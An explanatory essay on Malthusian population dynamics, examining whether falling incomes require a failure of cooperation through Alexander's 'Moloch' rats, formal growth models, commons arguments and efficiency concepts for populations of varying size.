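# Malthusian dynamics: how population growth lowers incomes without a failure of cooperation, and whether copyable minds would bring it back

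## Malthus's argument and how it came to be grouped with coordination failures

A Malthusian process is a feedback between population size and living standards. When income per head rises, couples marry sooner or more of their children survive, and the population grows. The larger population shares the same land, so each person produces and eats less, and this continues until the population stops growing. Income per head ends up roughly where it began, but there are more people. The process is named after Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798.

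Malthus's process also appears on lists of social "traps", next to arms races, polluted lakes and the prisoner's dilemma. This grouping implies that people end up poor because they failed to cooperate, but the feedback just described does not obviously require such a failure.

### The argument of 1798

Malthus was answering William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who expected society to go on improving towards perfection. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically, multiplying by the same factor in every period, while food grows arithmetically at best, increasing by the same amount in every period. He took population to double every twenty-five years. If both start at 1 and food gains 1 every twenty-five years, the ratio of population to food is 16 to 5 after a century and 512 to 10 after 225 years. Each person would then have about a fiftieth of the original ration, which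 is too little to live on, so something else must hold population down long before then.

ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a column on a history blog, says, "As an exercise in logic Malthus' point is inescapable." His premises are less secure, and the weakest is that food production grows arithmetically, but the argument does not need that one. Any food supply that grows more slowly than an unchecked population runs into the same limit. Later economists reached the same conclusion from diminishing returns, meaning that each added worker produces less when more workers share a fixed amount of land.

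Malthus sorted the things that hold numbers down into two kinds of check. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, and include late marriage, celibacy and birth control. Positive checks raise the death rate, and include hunger, disease and war. ("Positive" is no compliment here.)

Malthus also described how population and food supply adjust to each other in a cycle. Suppose a country grows just enough food to support seven million people in modest comfort. If the population reaches eight million before the harvest increases, each person's share falls by an eighth. There are now more labourers than there is work, and food prices rise, so real wages fall and labourers have to work harder to earn as much as before. Couples put off marriage because a family has become hard to support, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, labour is cheap, so farmers hire more workers, plough new land and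 manure the old fields until the food supply catches up with the population. Labourers are tolerably comfortable again, more couples marry, and the cycle restarts. Malthus thought that people had overlooked this cycle because money wages seldom fall during it, and usually stay the same while food prices rise.

It is hard to blame anyone in this account. Couples marry when they can afford to, and farmers hire when wages are low. Malthus remarked that farmers and capitalists even grow rich on cheap labour during the bad years.

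The cycle keeps returning to the subsistence income, the income at which a population exactly replaces itself. Despite its name, this income can be well above what people need to survive. If nearly everyone marries at eighteen, births may not fall to the level of deaths until people are going hungry. But if custom keeps people single until their late twenties, there are fewer births at every income, and the population can stop growing while most people still eat well. Malthus emphasized this more in the editions from 1803 onwards, arguing that a society that relied on preventive checks could have a higher standard of living than one whose population was limited by famine and plague.

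### What a collective action failure is

A collective action failure is an outcome that every participant likes less than another they could have reached by choosing differently together. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

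In the story, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms. Each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). The numbers below rank each suspect's outcomes from 3 (best) to 0 (worst), with Row's number first.

| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If Column confesses, Row gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Row therefore does better by confessing whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column, so both confess and get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the four payoffs temptation (3), reward (2), punishment (1) and sucker (0), and only their order matters.

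Both suspects would prefer the 2 they would each get if both stayed silent to the 1 they each get when both confess. Neither can get the 2 alone, because a suspect who stays silent while the other confesses gets 0. Another case has the same problem if its participants choose between moves and could reach an outcome they all prefer to the one they get.

### Alexander's rats

*Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2014, lists the Malthusian trap alongside the prisoner's dilemma. Moloch is the demonic god Allen Ginsberg blames in a poem for the ugliness of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for situations that the people in them hate but cannot change, which he calls multipolar traps. His first example is the prisoner's dilemma, followed by an auction in which people end up paying ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, and a lake polluted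 by a thousand fish farmers. The Malthusian trap is fourth, though Alexander qualifies it with "at least at its extremely pure theoretical limits". Later examples include sweatshops, arms races and cancer.

In his illustration, a few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their days eating and making art. Each has a dozen children, who each have a dozen more, and soon ten thousand rats fill the island. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die than in other sects. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. A sect that altruistically limits itself to two offspring per couple also disappears, because its neighbours have more offspring and outnumber it. A sect that takes up cannibalism may take over the island if cannibalism gives it an advantage.

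By the end of the list, Alexander's use of "Malthusian" has moved some way from Malthus's argument. He calls the victory of farmers over hunter-gatherers a classic Malthusian trap because agricultural peoples outcompeted the others even if their lives were worse. In his summary, the phrase covers any competition so intense that whoever refuses to sacrifice everything else to it dies out, whether or not population is outgrowing the food supply.

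### Two processes in one story

The rat story combines population growth with selection, though either can occur without the other. Selection is a change in a population's makeup that happens because some heritable types leave more descendants than others.

Suppose the rats on the island are all alike. They all make art, every couple has a dozen young, and no sect ever breaks away. If all the young survive, each generation is six times the size of the last, and a single pair has more than 15,000 descendants in the fifth generation. An island with room for 10,000 is by then full. After that, 5,000 couples bear 60,000 young in each generation, and 50,000 of those die before they can breed. The rats have become poor even though the survivors all still make art.

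Suppose instead that a keeper holds the population at ten thousand and brings in enough food that the amount per rat never falls. If the rats that skip art leave 5 per cent more surviving young than the rest, they still go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 190 generations, and art disappears.

A long reply to the essay on the blog Nintil draws the same distinction. According to the reply, Malthus's argument needs only a desire for offspring and limited resources, which together bring a population to the point where births equal deaths. Alexander added the idea that evolutionary pressure sacrifices art and other values. The reply also objects that cancer cells are not agents who could respond to incentives, and that the list mixes different problems generally. The distinction seems right for the rats. The two processes do make each other worse, because crowding causes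 the deaths that selection works on, and selection removes the restrained rats who might have eased the crowding. But they are still separate mechanisms, and an argument about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Neither story is a game as the table defines it. In the growth story, each rat breeds because it follows what Alexander calls its "genetic imperative", without weighing one move against another. The selection story doesn't require any artist to notice that foraging is more advantageous and switch to it, because the artists who go on making art leave fewer descendants than the foragers.

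### Is "Moloch" a family of games?

In the podcast interview *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (Clearer Thinking, 2023), Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now works on game theory and catastrophic risk, groups tragedies of the commons, coordination problems, social dilemmas and arms races under the name Moloch. She describes the two-person prisoner's dilemma as the simplest form, and the real cases as usually the same dilemma with many players. This grouping is attractive partly because the cases share remedies. Boeree and her host discuss several: heavier penalties for the harmful act, better information about what others are doing, a governing body, and commitments that people can't back out of.

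Her examples also have in common that the participants would rather not do the harmful thing but do it because others will. A cattle farmer at the edge of the Amazon clears forest, expecting that the farmer down the road will clear it anyway. Parents don't usually have children for that reason. The rat with a dozen young would presumably have had a dozen on an empty island, as the first rats in the story did. There are human exceptions, such as sects that raise large families to outnumber their rivals, but Malthus's argument doesn't depend on them.

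*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* takes the opposite view and objects to reducing Moloch to standard collective action problems. It argues that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit Alexander's own summary of what his traps share. A suspect who confesses gets a higher payoff, but he hasn't become more competitive by giving up a common value. A suspect who stays silent does badly but doesn't die out. Nothing gets steadily worse, because the game ends after one move. The summary fits the rats, the sweatshops and the cancer much better, and the essay concludes that Alexander is really describing an evolutionary process.

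The model it proposes is the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. Take a very large population in which every individual is either a cooperator or a defector for life. Chance pairs them off to play the game, and they reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. Write *x* for the share of cooperators. The replicator equation, the standard rule for such populations, has each type's share grow or shrink according to whether its payoff is above or below the average:

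d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>D</sub>)

Here *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> are the expected payoffs of a cooperator and a defector who meet a random partner. With the numbers in the table above, *f*<sub>C</sub> = 2*x* and *f*<sub>D</sub> = 1 + 2*x*. The defector always earns 1 more, so the share of cooperators falls towards zero from any starting point below 100 per cent. The average payoff, 1 + *x*, falls with it from 2 towards 1.

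This is a decent model of how the art vanished. The payoffs are those of a dilemma, yet no individual makes a choice. It doesn't model Malthus's argument, because the equation tracks only each type's share of the population, not the population's size. Average payoff falls in the model because one type replaces another. In Malthus's cycle it falls because eight million people are sharing the food of seven million, which could happen even if they were all of one type. The essay is therefore right that the game reading misdescribes the rats, but its alternative covers only selection and leaves out population growth.

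The game reading still has some merit. Alexander observes that anyone looking down on the island could see that the rats should keep their numbers comfortably low. The reply on Nintil suggests that they could agree to limit consumption and punish defectors, or divide the island into private plots whose owners restrict births at home. Such measures might work, but cooperation can solve a problem that a failure to cooperate did not cause, just as villagers have to cooperate to build a dyke against floods caused by rain.

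It is also unclear who the participants are. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma exist in all four cells of the table, so we can ask each of them which cell they prefer. But if the island had stayed at two thousand rats, most of the ten thousand that now go hungry would never have existed, so it is odd to say they would have preferred that outcome. The same reply points out that a utilitarian need not consider the crowded island worse, given what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small and happy one. Anyone who treats breeding as a many-player dilemma, as Garrett Hardin did when he compared parents to herdsmen on a common pasture, has to say which living people lose by it and whether anyone else gains what they lose.

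Malthus can be quoted on both sides of the question of whether incomes fall only if some people choose badly, or whether a population in which every couple chose sensibly would end up just as poor. The labourers in his cycle behave prudently throughout and grow poor anyway. Yet he also wrote that if people fill the earth with the sickly and miserable, and suffer for it, they should blame "our irrational mode of executing" the divine command to multiply. The question therefore has to be settled by evidence.

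## The formal model of falling incomes without bad choices

We can settle part of that question with algebra. If people still end up poor in a model where every parent chooses sensibly, poverty of this kind does not require bad choices. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) gives a version of the model in only a few lines.

### Output, children and the next generation

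The economy in the model makes a single good, which we can think of as food, from land and labour. Write *L* for the number of workers, *X* for the amount of land and *A* for the level of technology, which here includes soil quality, climate and irrigation as well as knowledge of farming. Total output is (*AX*)<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>, where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on land rather than labour. Dividing by *L* gives output per worker, which is also each worker's income:

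*y* = (*AX*/*L*)<sup>α</sup>

Income therefore depends on the amount of effective land per worker. If α is 0.5 and the number of workers quadruples, total output only doubles, so each worker earns half as much as before.

*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a draft chapter of the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), explains why each extra worker adds less than the one before. A peasant alone on fifty acres does best to keep cattle or sheep that mostly fend for themselves. With a second worker, he can also keep milk cows. With several more, he can plough and grow grain, which yields more per acre but takes far more work. With still more, he can turn the land into vegetable gardens weeded by hand. In coastal China and Japan around 1800, one acre could support a family, while England had nearly twenty acres for every farm worker.

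People in the model live for two periods. Their parent supports them in childhood. In adulthood they work, earn *y*, and divide it between their own consumption, *c*, and raising *n* children. For simplicity, each child has one parent, so the population is steady when *n* is 1. Raising each child takes ρ (rho) units of the good, so *c* + ρ*n* = *y*.

Parents want both consumption and children, and their satisfaction is *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>*n*<sup>γ</sup>. Here γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they want children. A parent has found the best division when one more unit of income would add the same satisfaction whichever way she spent it, which means that γ/(ρ*n*) = (1 − γ)/*c*. Together with the budget, this makes her spend the share γ of her income on children and the rest on herself. The best number of children is therefore

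*n* = γ*y*/ρ

A parent with twice the income has twice as many children. The next generation has *n* times as many workers on the same land, which divides income by *n*<sup>α</sup>. Putting in the value of *n* gives the next generation's income:

*y*<sub>next</sub> = *y*/*n*<sup>α</sup> = (ρ/γ)<sup>α</sup>*y*<sup>1−α</sup>

Income stops changing when *y*<sub>next</sub> equals *y*, and the only positive income at which this happens is

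*y* = ρ/γ

The subsistence income is ρ/γ. A parent who earns this and spends the share γ on children spends ρ, the cost of one child, so she replaces herself. If income is higher, parents have more than one child each and the next generation is poorer, while if it is lower, they have fewer than one and the next generation is richer.

### An example in which technology doubles

Let α be 0.5, *AX* be 100, and ρ and γ both be 0.25, so that ρ/γ is 1. The steady state then has 100 workers, who each earn 1 and spend a quarter of it on children. Suppose technology doubles once, raising *AX* to 200.

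| Generation | Workers | Income per worker | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| First | 100 | 1.41 | 141 |
| Second | 141 | 1.19 | 168 |
| Third | 168 | 1.09 | 183 |
| Fourth | 183 | 1.04 | 192 |
| Long run | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |

The first generation's income rises by 41 per cent, and each person has 1.41 children because they can afford them. Roughly half of the remaining gain then disappears with every generation. Total output never falls and ends up twice as large, but it is then shared among twice as many people.

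An epidemic produces the same path for income. If half of the original 100 workers die and technology doesn't change, the 50 survivors have twice as much land each and earn 1.41. Their children earn 1.19 and their grandchildren 1.09, as the population rises through 71, 84 and 92 back towards 100. Ashraf and Galor use the Black Death as their example of such a temporary gain.

### What sets long-run income

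Neither *A* nor *X* appears in ρ/γ. Better ploughs or new land raise income for a few generations, and they raise the population permanently. Lucas (2004), in *The Industrial Revolution*, applies this to world history. He puts world population at around 160 million in the year 0 and perhaps 700 million in 1750, so if income per person stayed the same, total production must have grown about fourfold. (The constant income is an assumption of his, rather than something he measured.)

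This holds for improvements that eventually stop. If technology keeps improving, the population never quite catches up, and income settles somewhat above ρ/γ. Voigtländer and Voth (2009), in *Malthusian Dynamism and the Rise of Europe*, estimated this gap using a similar model with separate birth and death rates. In their model, productivity growth of 0.1 per cent a year, a plausible rate for early modern Europe, keeps income less than 5 per cent higher than it would be without that growth. Keeping it 30 per cent higher would take growth of about 0.7 per cent a year, a rate they say was not observed before the second half of the nineteenth century.

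The formula for subsistence income, ρ/γ, also has no term for calories. Subsistence income is high when children are expensive or parents don't much want them, whether or not anyone is hungry. Clark's chapter compares England in 1400 and 1650, when the population was stable and income was therefore, by definition, at subsistence. A farm labourer's daily wage could buy about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650, while two pounds a day would have kept him fit for work. In the numerical example, doubling the cost of a child to 0.5 doubles the subsistence income to 2, and the same land then supports 25 workers instead of 100.

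Deaths don't appear in the formula because Ashraf and Galor count only surviving children. Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf (2010), in *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World*, have parents pay for every birth, although a fraction *d* of children die before adulthood. With that change, a surviving child in Ashraf and Galor's model costs ρ/(1 − *d*), and the subsistence income becomes

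*y* = ρ/(γ(1 − *d*))

If one child in five dies, income in the example settles at 1.25 instead of 1, with 64 workers instead of 100. The result is the same if no child dies but parents want children less and spend 20 per cent of their income on them instead of 25.

A society can raise its incomes by having fewer children or through a higher death rate, but the first lengthens lives and the second shortens them. Clark's chapter points out that in a stable population, life expectancy at birth is one divided by the birth rate. It is 30 years with 33 births a year per thousand people, and 50 years with 20 births.

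Clark notoriously concluded from this that war, disorder and bad sanitation "were the friends of mankind before 1800". A critique on the economics site Econlib (2007) calls the claim bizarre and denies that the Malthusian model implies it. I think whether the model implies it depends on the kind of deaths.

Like the epidemic above, a single massacre benefits the survivors, but the benefit fades as the population recovers. Starvation deaths caused by falling income don't change *d* either, since they are part of how the population returns to its steady state. Only causes of death that persist at every income, such as endemic disease, raise long-run income.

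Voigtländer and Voth defend a version of Clark's claim that meets this condition. They argue that after the Black Death, frequent wars, trade and crowded, filthy towns spread disease, together adding more than one percentage point to a yearly death rate of about 3 per cent. In their model, this raises long-run income by up to 20 per cent. Late marriage adds more than 10 per cent if it prevented a quarter of births. These figures depend on how strongly they assume births and deaths respond to income.

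### Whether anyone in the model chooses badly

A parent can choose *n* knowing only her own income and what a child costs. She doesn't have to predict how many children her neighbours will have, or try to have more than they do. A suspect in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to predict what the other will do either, yet both suspects would gain from a binding agreement to stay silent. So we should check whether the parents would gain from one to have fewer children.

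In the first generation after technology doubles, each parent earns 1.41, spends 0.35 on 1.41 children and consumes 1.06, which gives her a satisfaction of 1.14. If all 100 parents agreed to have one child each, each parent would consume 1.16, but her satisfaction would fall to 1.12. Their children would earn 1.41 instead of 1.19, but the children don't make the choice. Since no parent would want the agreement, the parents have not suffered a collective action failure.

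The model assumes that parents enjoy having children but don't care how well those children will live, so it is fair to object that it reaches its result too easily. Córdoba and Liu (2022), in *Malthusian stagnation is efficient*, studied fully rational parents who value their descendants' welfare and leave them land. In their model, long-run consumption still doesn't depend on technology or the amount of land, and it still rises with the cost of raising a child.

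Córdoba and Liu then replaced the parents' decisions with those of a benevolent planner who chooses how much everyone consumes and how many children they have. The planner also uses new land to support more people at the same level of consumption, and does the same with better technology if output follows a formula like Ashraf and Galor's. Córdoba and Liu conclude that stagnation need not come from the irrationality Malthus blamed. Their planner gives weight to everyone who might be born, but they also prove a different form of efficiency for a planner who cares only about the people alive at the start.

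In Ashraf and Galor's model, each worker receives an equal share of output, including the part that would otherwise go to landowners as rent, so the model doesn't show whether it matters who owns the land.

### The two assumptions that carry the result

According to Ashraf and Galor, the same predictions follow from any model in which population grows faster when living standards rise, and the fixed supply of land causes diminishing returns to labour. Weil and Wilde (2010), in *How Relevant Is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, name the same two components. They add that population may respond to income for purely biological reasons, or because would-be parents react to their circumstances. The model therefore does not require careful parents, and would apply equally to Alexander's rats.

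Suppose first that every adult has exactly one child, so population doesn't respond to income. When technology doubles, income rises to 1.41 and stays there. Córdoba and Liu get the same result when they fix the number of children in their model. Lucas explains that modern growth theory, which Robert Solow began in the 1950s, also assumes a fixed rate of population growth. In that theory, continuous improvements in technology raise income indefinitely.

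But without the response, nothing stops income from falling either. If every adult had 1.1 children however poor they were, income in the example would fall by almost 5 per cent a generation, unless technology improved by a tenth each generation. The response can also weaken or reverse, for instance if raising children takes parents' time, which becomes more valuable as wages rise.

Now suppose that population responds to income but land is not scarce, because people can always clear more of equal quality. Extra workers then don't lower anyone's income. If income rises to 1.41, it stays there, and the population grows by 41 per cent in every generation.

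The model also has only one good, and adding a second can change the result. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, imagines an economy that produces bread and flowers. People enjoy both, but only bread makes the population grow. If people get better at growing flowers, the population adjusts until everyone has about as much bread as before, and they keep the extra flowers. Living standards can then rise without limit even though population responds to income and land is fixed. Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Entertaining Malthus*, likewise add a second good that affects living standards but not population growth.

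Sharp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at relative prices. When industry becomes more productive, manufactured goods become cheaper relative to food, so children become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Parents then have fewer children, and the subsistence income rises. More productive farming has no such effect. So the claim that technology cannot raise long-run income is most likely to hold for technology that produces food.

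Wu points out that if living standards stagnated for millennia, luxury production must have improved no faster than food production, and Malthus's mechanism doesn't explain why. His explanation is that people usually migrated from places rich in food to places rich in luxuries and took their food-producing techniques with them. In his simulations, even a slight bias of this kind holds back a strong tendency for living standards to grow.

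### What a model of this kind can show

The model refutes the claim that Malthusian poverty requires bad choices or a failure to cooperate, because a single consistent counterexample is enough to do so. It can't show that any real society worked this way.

The model is also too easy to fit to the facts. It defines subsistence income as whatever income keeps the population steady, so a stable population is compatible with any wage. Wu complains that "with enough ad hocery, Malthusian theory can be reconciled with almost any fact".

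Persson (2008), in *The Malthus delusion*, accuses Clark of rejecting evidence because it contradicts the model. The economist Angus Maddison had estimated that income per person in western Europe more than doubled between the year 1 and 1820, and Clark dismissed his estimates as inconsistent with the logic of a Malthusian economy. Maddison's early figures may well be unreliable, but their conflict with the model is not evidence that they are.

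Income records alone, even accurate ones, are a weak test of whether an economy is Malthusian. DeLong (2026) simulated a Malthusian economy with random shocks such as plagues and good harvests. In one run, living standards rose for 500 years, suddenly collapsed, and then changed little for the next 400. Someone who saw only that series could easily conclude that the economy was not Malthusian, although DeLong had built Malthusian feedback into it.

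A better test measures each part of the feedback separately. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870, sets out the four equations that most such research uses. In the first three, real wages fall as population grows, birth rates rise with wages, and death rates fall as wages rise. The fourth updates the population each year by adding births and subtracting deaths. Researchers can then find, for example, that births respond to wages in some period while deaths do not, which they could not learn from a single series of incomes.

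## Whether overpopulation is a tragedy of the commons

The parents in Ashraf and Galor's model have no reason to agree on smaller families, partly because they don't care how well their children will live. If parents do care, and workers share the harvest equally because the land is open to all, the model becomes a tragedy of the commons, the best-known example of a collective action failure.

### Hardin's argument

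The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in a 1968 essay. In his example, herdsmen share a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on all the herds. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Economists had analysed open resources before him, but as Fischel notes, Hardin had a broader idea of what counts as a commons, and population growth was his main target. One of the essay's headings was "freedom to breed is intolerable".

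Hardin wrote that if each family lived only on its own resources and the children of improvident parents starved, the public would have no stake in how many children anyone had. But a welfare state feeds and schools other people's children, so parents don't bear the full cost of a child. If people are free to breed and everyone born has an equal right to the commons, they will have too many children for the same reason that herders overgraze a shared pasture. He thought appeals to conscience would be self-defeating, so he recommended coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

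Hardin concedes that breeding is a commons problem only where people outside the family help support the children. But a stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on there being a welfare state. Every additional worker lowers the wages of all the others, and no parent takes this into account when deciding whether to have another child. Parents everywhere would then be in the same position as Hardin's herdsmen.

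### The same crowding on private and open land

Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and workers, which is the earlier formula with α = 0.5. There are 100 units of land, and the number of workers rises from 100 to 200.

If the land is private, landowners hire workers until the last one adds only as much as his wage, and they keep the rest of the output as rent. If the land is open, nobody collects rent, and everyone takes an equal share of the output.

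| | 100 workers | 200 workers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100.0 | 141.4 | +41.4 |
| **Private land** | | | |
| Wage of each worker | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Total pay of the first 100 workers | 50.0 | 35.4 | −14.6 |
| Total rent of the landowners | 50.0 | 70.7 | +20.7 |
| **Open land** | | | |
| Income of each worker | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.29 |
| Total income of the first 100 workers | 100.0 | 70.7 | −29.3 |

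Workers' pay falls by 29 per cent in both cases. On private land, the first 100 workers lose 14.6, but the landowners gain 20.7. This is a pecuniary externality, a cost imposed on others through prices or wages and matched by someone else's gain. The newcomers add 41.4 to output and earn 35.4, so the original population as a whole loses nothing.

On open land, the newcomers also add 41.4 but take 70.7. The first 100 workers lose the difference, 29.3. This is a real externality, an uncompensated loss that lowers what the group as a whole can have.

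The landowners' gain doesn't help a labourer whose wage has fallen by almost a third. He may have a good complaint about who owns the land, but he can't say that everyone would have done better by cooperating. If the first 100 workers wanted a pact to keep numbers down, the landowners would refuse. The workers couldn't buy their consent, because the pact would save the workers 14.6 and they would have to pay the landowners at least 20.7.

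On open land, such a pact can help everyone. A parent stops having children when one more would barely be worth having. If all parents had slightly fewer, each would give up very little, and everyone's share of the harvest would rise. This holds only if crowding matters to the parents, either because they are still working when the new workers arrive or because they care how their children will live. The parents in Ashraf and Galor's model meet neither condition, so they would refuse the pact even though their land is open.

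Income per head is a poor guide to whether population growth makes existing people poorer. Suppose that the first 100 workers own one unit of land each, and each earns 1.00, half as wages and half as rent. When 100 landless workers arrive, income per head falls from 1.00 to 0.71, but each of the original workers now earns 1.06, with 0.35 from wages and 0.71 from rent.

### What changes when children inherit land

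Unlike those newcomers, real ones have parents and may inherit from them. In *What Was the Industrial Revolution?* (2018), Lucas compares hunter-gatherers who share their territory with farmers who own their land and divide it equally among their children. He had made a similar comparison in his *Lectures on Economic Growth* (2002). According to a review of that book, Times Higher Education's *Making connections from Marx to Malthus* (2002), he then considered a third case with landlords and landless workers.

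Parents in both of Lucas's economies value their own consumption, the number of their children, and how well each child will live. Write η (eta) for the weight they put on the number of children and β (beta) for the weight they put on each child's welfare. Hunter-gatherers spend this share of their income on raising children:

η/(1 − β + η)

Farmers spend a smaller share:

(η − αβ)/(1 − β + η)

The term αβ is there because a farmer with more children leaves each of them a smaller plot. A hunter-gatherer's children share territory with everyone else's, so having fewer children would not make each one noticeably richer. As a result, farmers have fewer children than hunter-gatherers at any given income.

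The effect of this on long-run income follows from Lucas's equations, though he doesn't state it. If α, β and η are all 0.5, a child costs 0.25, and there are still 100 units of land, then hunter-gatherers spend half their income on children, and their population settles at 400 people with an income of 0.50 each. Farmers spend a quarter of their income on children, and their population settles at 100 people with an income of 1.00 each.

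The difference comes from a collective action failure. If the hunter-gatherers chose one family size together, they would face the same trade-off as a farming family, because doubling their numbers would halve the territory for each child. They would choose smaller families and be better off by their own standards. So Hardin's argument applies to them, and Malthusian poverty can be partly a commons problem.

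But private ownership doesn't stop the Malthusian feedback. In Lucas's equations, doubling the farmers' land still only doubles their number, even though they no longer have a commons problem. Solving the commons problem raises the subsistence income, and the feedback then returns incomes to this higher level.

Lucas adds that any family with no land to pass on is in the same situation as the hunter-gatherers. Landless labourers therefore have larger families than landowners with the same income. But large families alone don't show that a commons problem exists. If the labourers' children work for wages on private land, there is no commons problem, because each child earns only what he adds to output, as in the table.

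### How to compare populations of different people

Economists usually call an outcome Pareto efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt (2006), in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth*, explain why this definition fails when the number of people can vary. For example, one outcome might have two people who consume one unit each, and another might have one person who consumes two. The definition requires comparing how well off each person is in both outcomes, but one of the people exists only in the first.

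They propose two replacements, A-efficiency and P-efficiency.

An outcome is A-efficient (A for "alive") if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, counting only the people who are alive in both. Children who are never born aren't counted, but they can still affect the comparison through parents or siblings who would have liked to have them.

An outcome is P-efficient (P for "populations") if no feasible alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off, counting everyone who might ever be born. Applying this definition requires assigning a level of welfare to people who are never born.

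Suppose that a mother would be happiest with two children, that each child would have the same income however many siblings it had, and that any life is better than never being born. Two is then the only A-efficient number of children. If she had three, having two instead would make her better off without affecting the other two. But three is P-efficient, because the third child would be worse off not existing. If any life is better than never being born, no population is too large by the standard of P-efficiency.

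A-efficiency avoids guesses about what the unborn would prefer, but its rankings can be circular. Each comparison can involve a different group of people, so one outcome can rank above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

Usually, neither standard picks out a single best population. In one of Golosov and colleagues' examples, a parent has 100 units of goods, and each child costs 24 to raise. The parent's welfare is the sum of the square roots of what each family member consumes. She would most like two children, which gives each of the three family members 17.3 units. If she has one child, they get 38 each, which is worse for her and much better for the child. Both outcomes are A-efficient. Moving from one child to two without hurting the first would leave 7 each for the parent and the second child, making the parent worse off. The parent and her first child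 have different interests, and efficiency doesn't determine whose should prevail.

### When private choices about children are efficient

Golosov and colleagues then prove that private choices about children are efficient in both senses under three main conditions. One family's choices may affect other families only through prices. Each family must treat prices as given. Each family must also manage its own affairs efficiently, so that no rearrangement within its budget would help one member without harming another.

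Scarce land does not violate these conditions. In an example from Golosov and colleagues, the people alive at the start own all the land and sell it to a firm. If parents have more children, the price of land rises and the real wage falls, as in the private half of the table above. Golosov and colleagues compare having more children to working longer hours, which also lowers other people's wages without being inefficient. The result doesn't depend on what parents want from having children, as long as the three conditions hold.

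They complain that people who worry about overpopulation often confuse the two kinds of externality. For example, they quote the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said that countries are overpopulated when they live on their capital, such as rich soil, biodiversity and groundwater. These resources differ in who bears the loss when they are overused. A farmer who wears out his own soil lowers the value of his own farm, but if anyone can pump from an aquifer, whoever pumps too much leaves less for everyone else.

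The third condition is the most demanding. Golosov and colleagues show that it holds if each generation cares about its descendants in the right way and can leave them money or debts, or if parents can effectively dictate what their descendants do. Real families are somewhere in between, and their choices can be inefficient for reasons within the family. In one example, a parent decides not to have a child because she expects the child to spend everything on drugs. She would rather have a child who bought food than no child, and the child would rather exist on those terms, but it can't make a binding promise before it is born. The theorem therefore shows that scarce land alone doesn't make birth rates inefficient, though actual birth rates may still be inefficient for other reasons.

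### An example of too many births

Pollution violates the first condition because it harms other families directly. *Supplement to “Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth”* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) describes an economy in which parents divide their goods between their own consumption and raising children. The children then work, and all their production pollutes the air they share. Without a tax, they produce too much by either standard of efficiency.

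The usual remedy is a tax on output equal to the harm it does to others. In this example, the tax corrects how much each person produces, but parents still have too many children by the A-efficiency standard. Every additional person pollutes, even at the right level of output per person, and parents ignore the harm their child does to others. An A-efficient outcome also requires a tax on each child.

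One tax isn't enough, partly because the government pays the revenue out to everyone in equal shares. An additional child therefore gets back as much as it pays in tax, so its parents don't take the cost into account. This is much like Hardin's combination of freedom to breed with an equal right to the commons.

The tax on children helps the parents and the children who are born anyway, but not the children it prevents from being born, so by the P-efficiency standard it does not improve on the output tax alone.

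Golosov and colleagues mention another possible cause of too many births. People who can't buy an annuity, which pays an income for life, may instead have children to support them in old age. With better insurance, fewer people would be born, and those alive in both cases would be better off. But if each new person brings ideas that others use for free, this externality leads parents to have too few children, which is inefficient by both standards.

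### An example of too few births

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2013), in *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility*, found another reason for too few births. ("OLG" means "overlapping generations".) Parents pay to raise children, but in most modern countries the children own what they later earn, so the parents don't get the return on what they spent.

In their simplest example, people get no pleasure from children. Adults save for old age, and production in the next period needs both their savings and young workers. If children keep all the wages they later earn, nobody has children. The next period then has no workers, so nothing is produced and the old have nothing to eat, however much they saved. Every adult would prefer to live in a society where people had children, but each would rather leave the expense to others.

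Now suppose that parents have a right to part of each child's wages. Children become an investment that competes with savings, so people have some children. Both generations are better off, as long as the children would rather live on the rest of their wages than never have been born. The underlying problem is a missing contract. Children might gladly promise to repay the cost of raising them in exchange for being born, but they can't sign before they are born and have no reason to sign afterwards.

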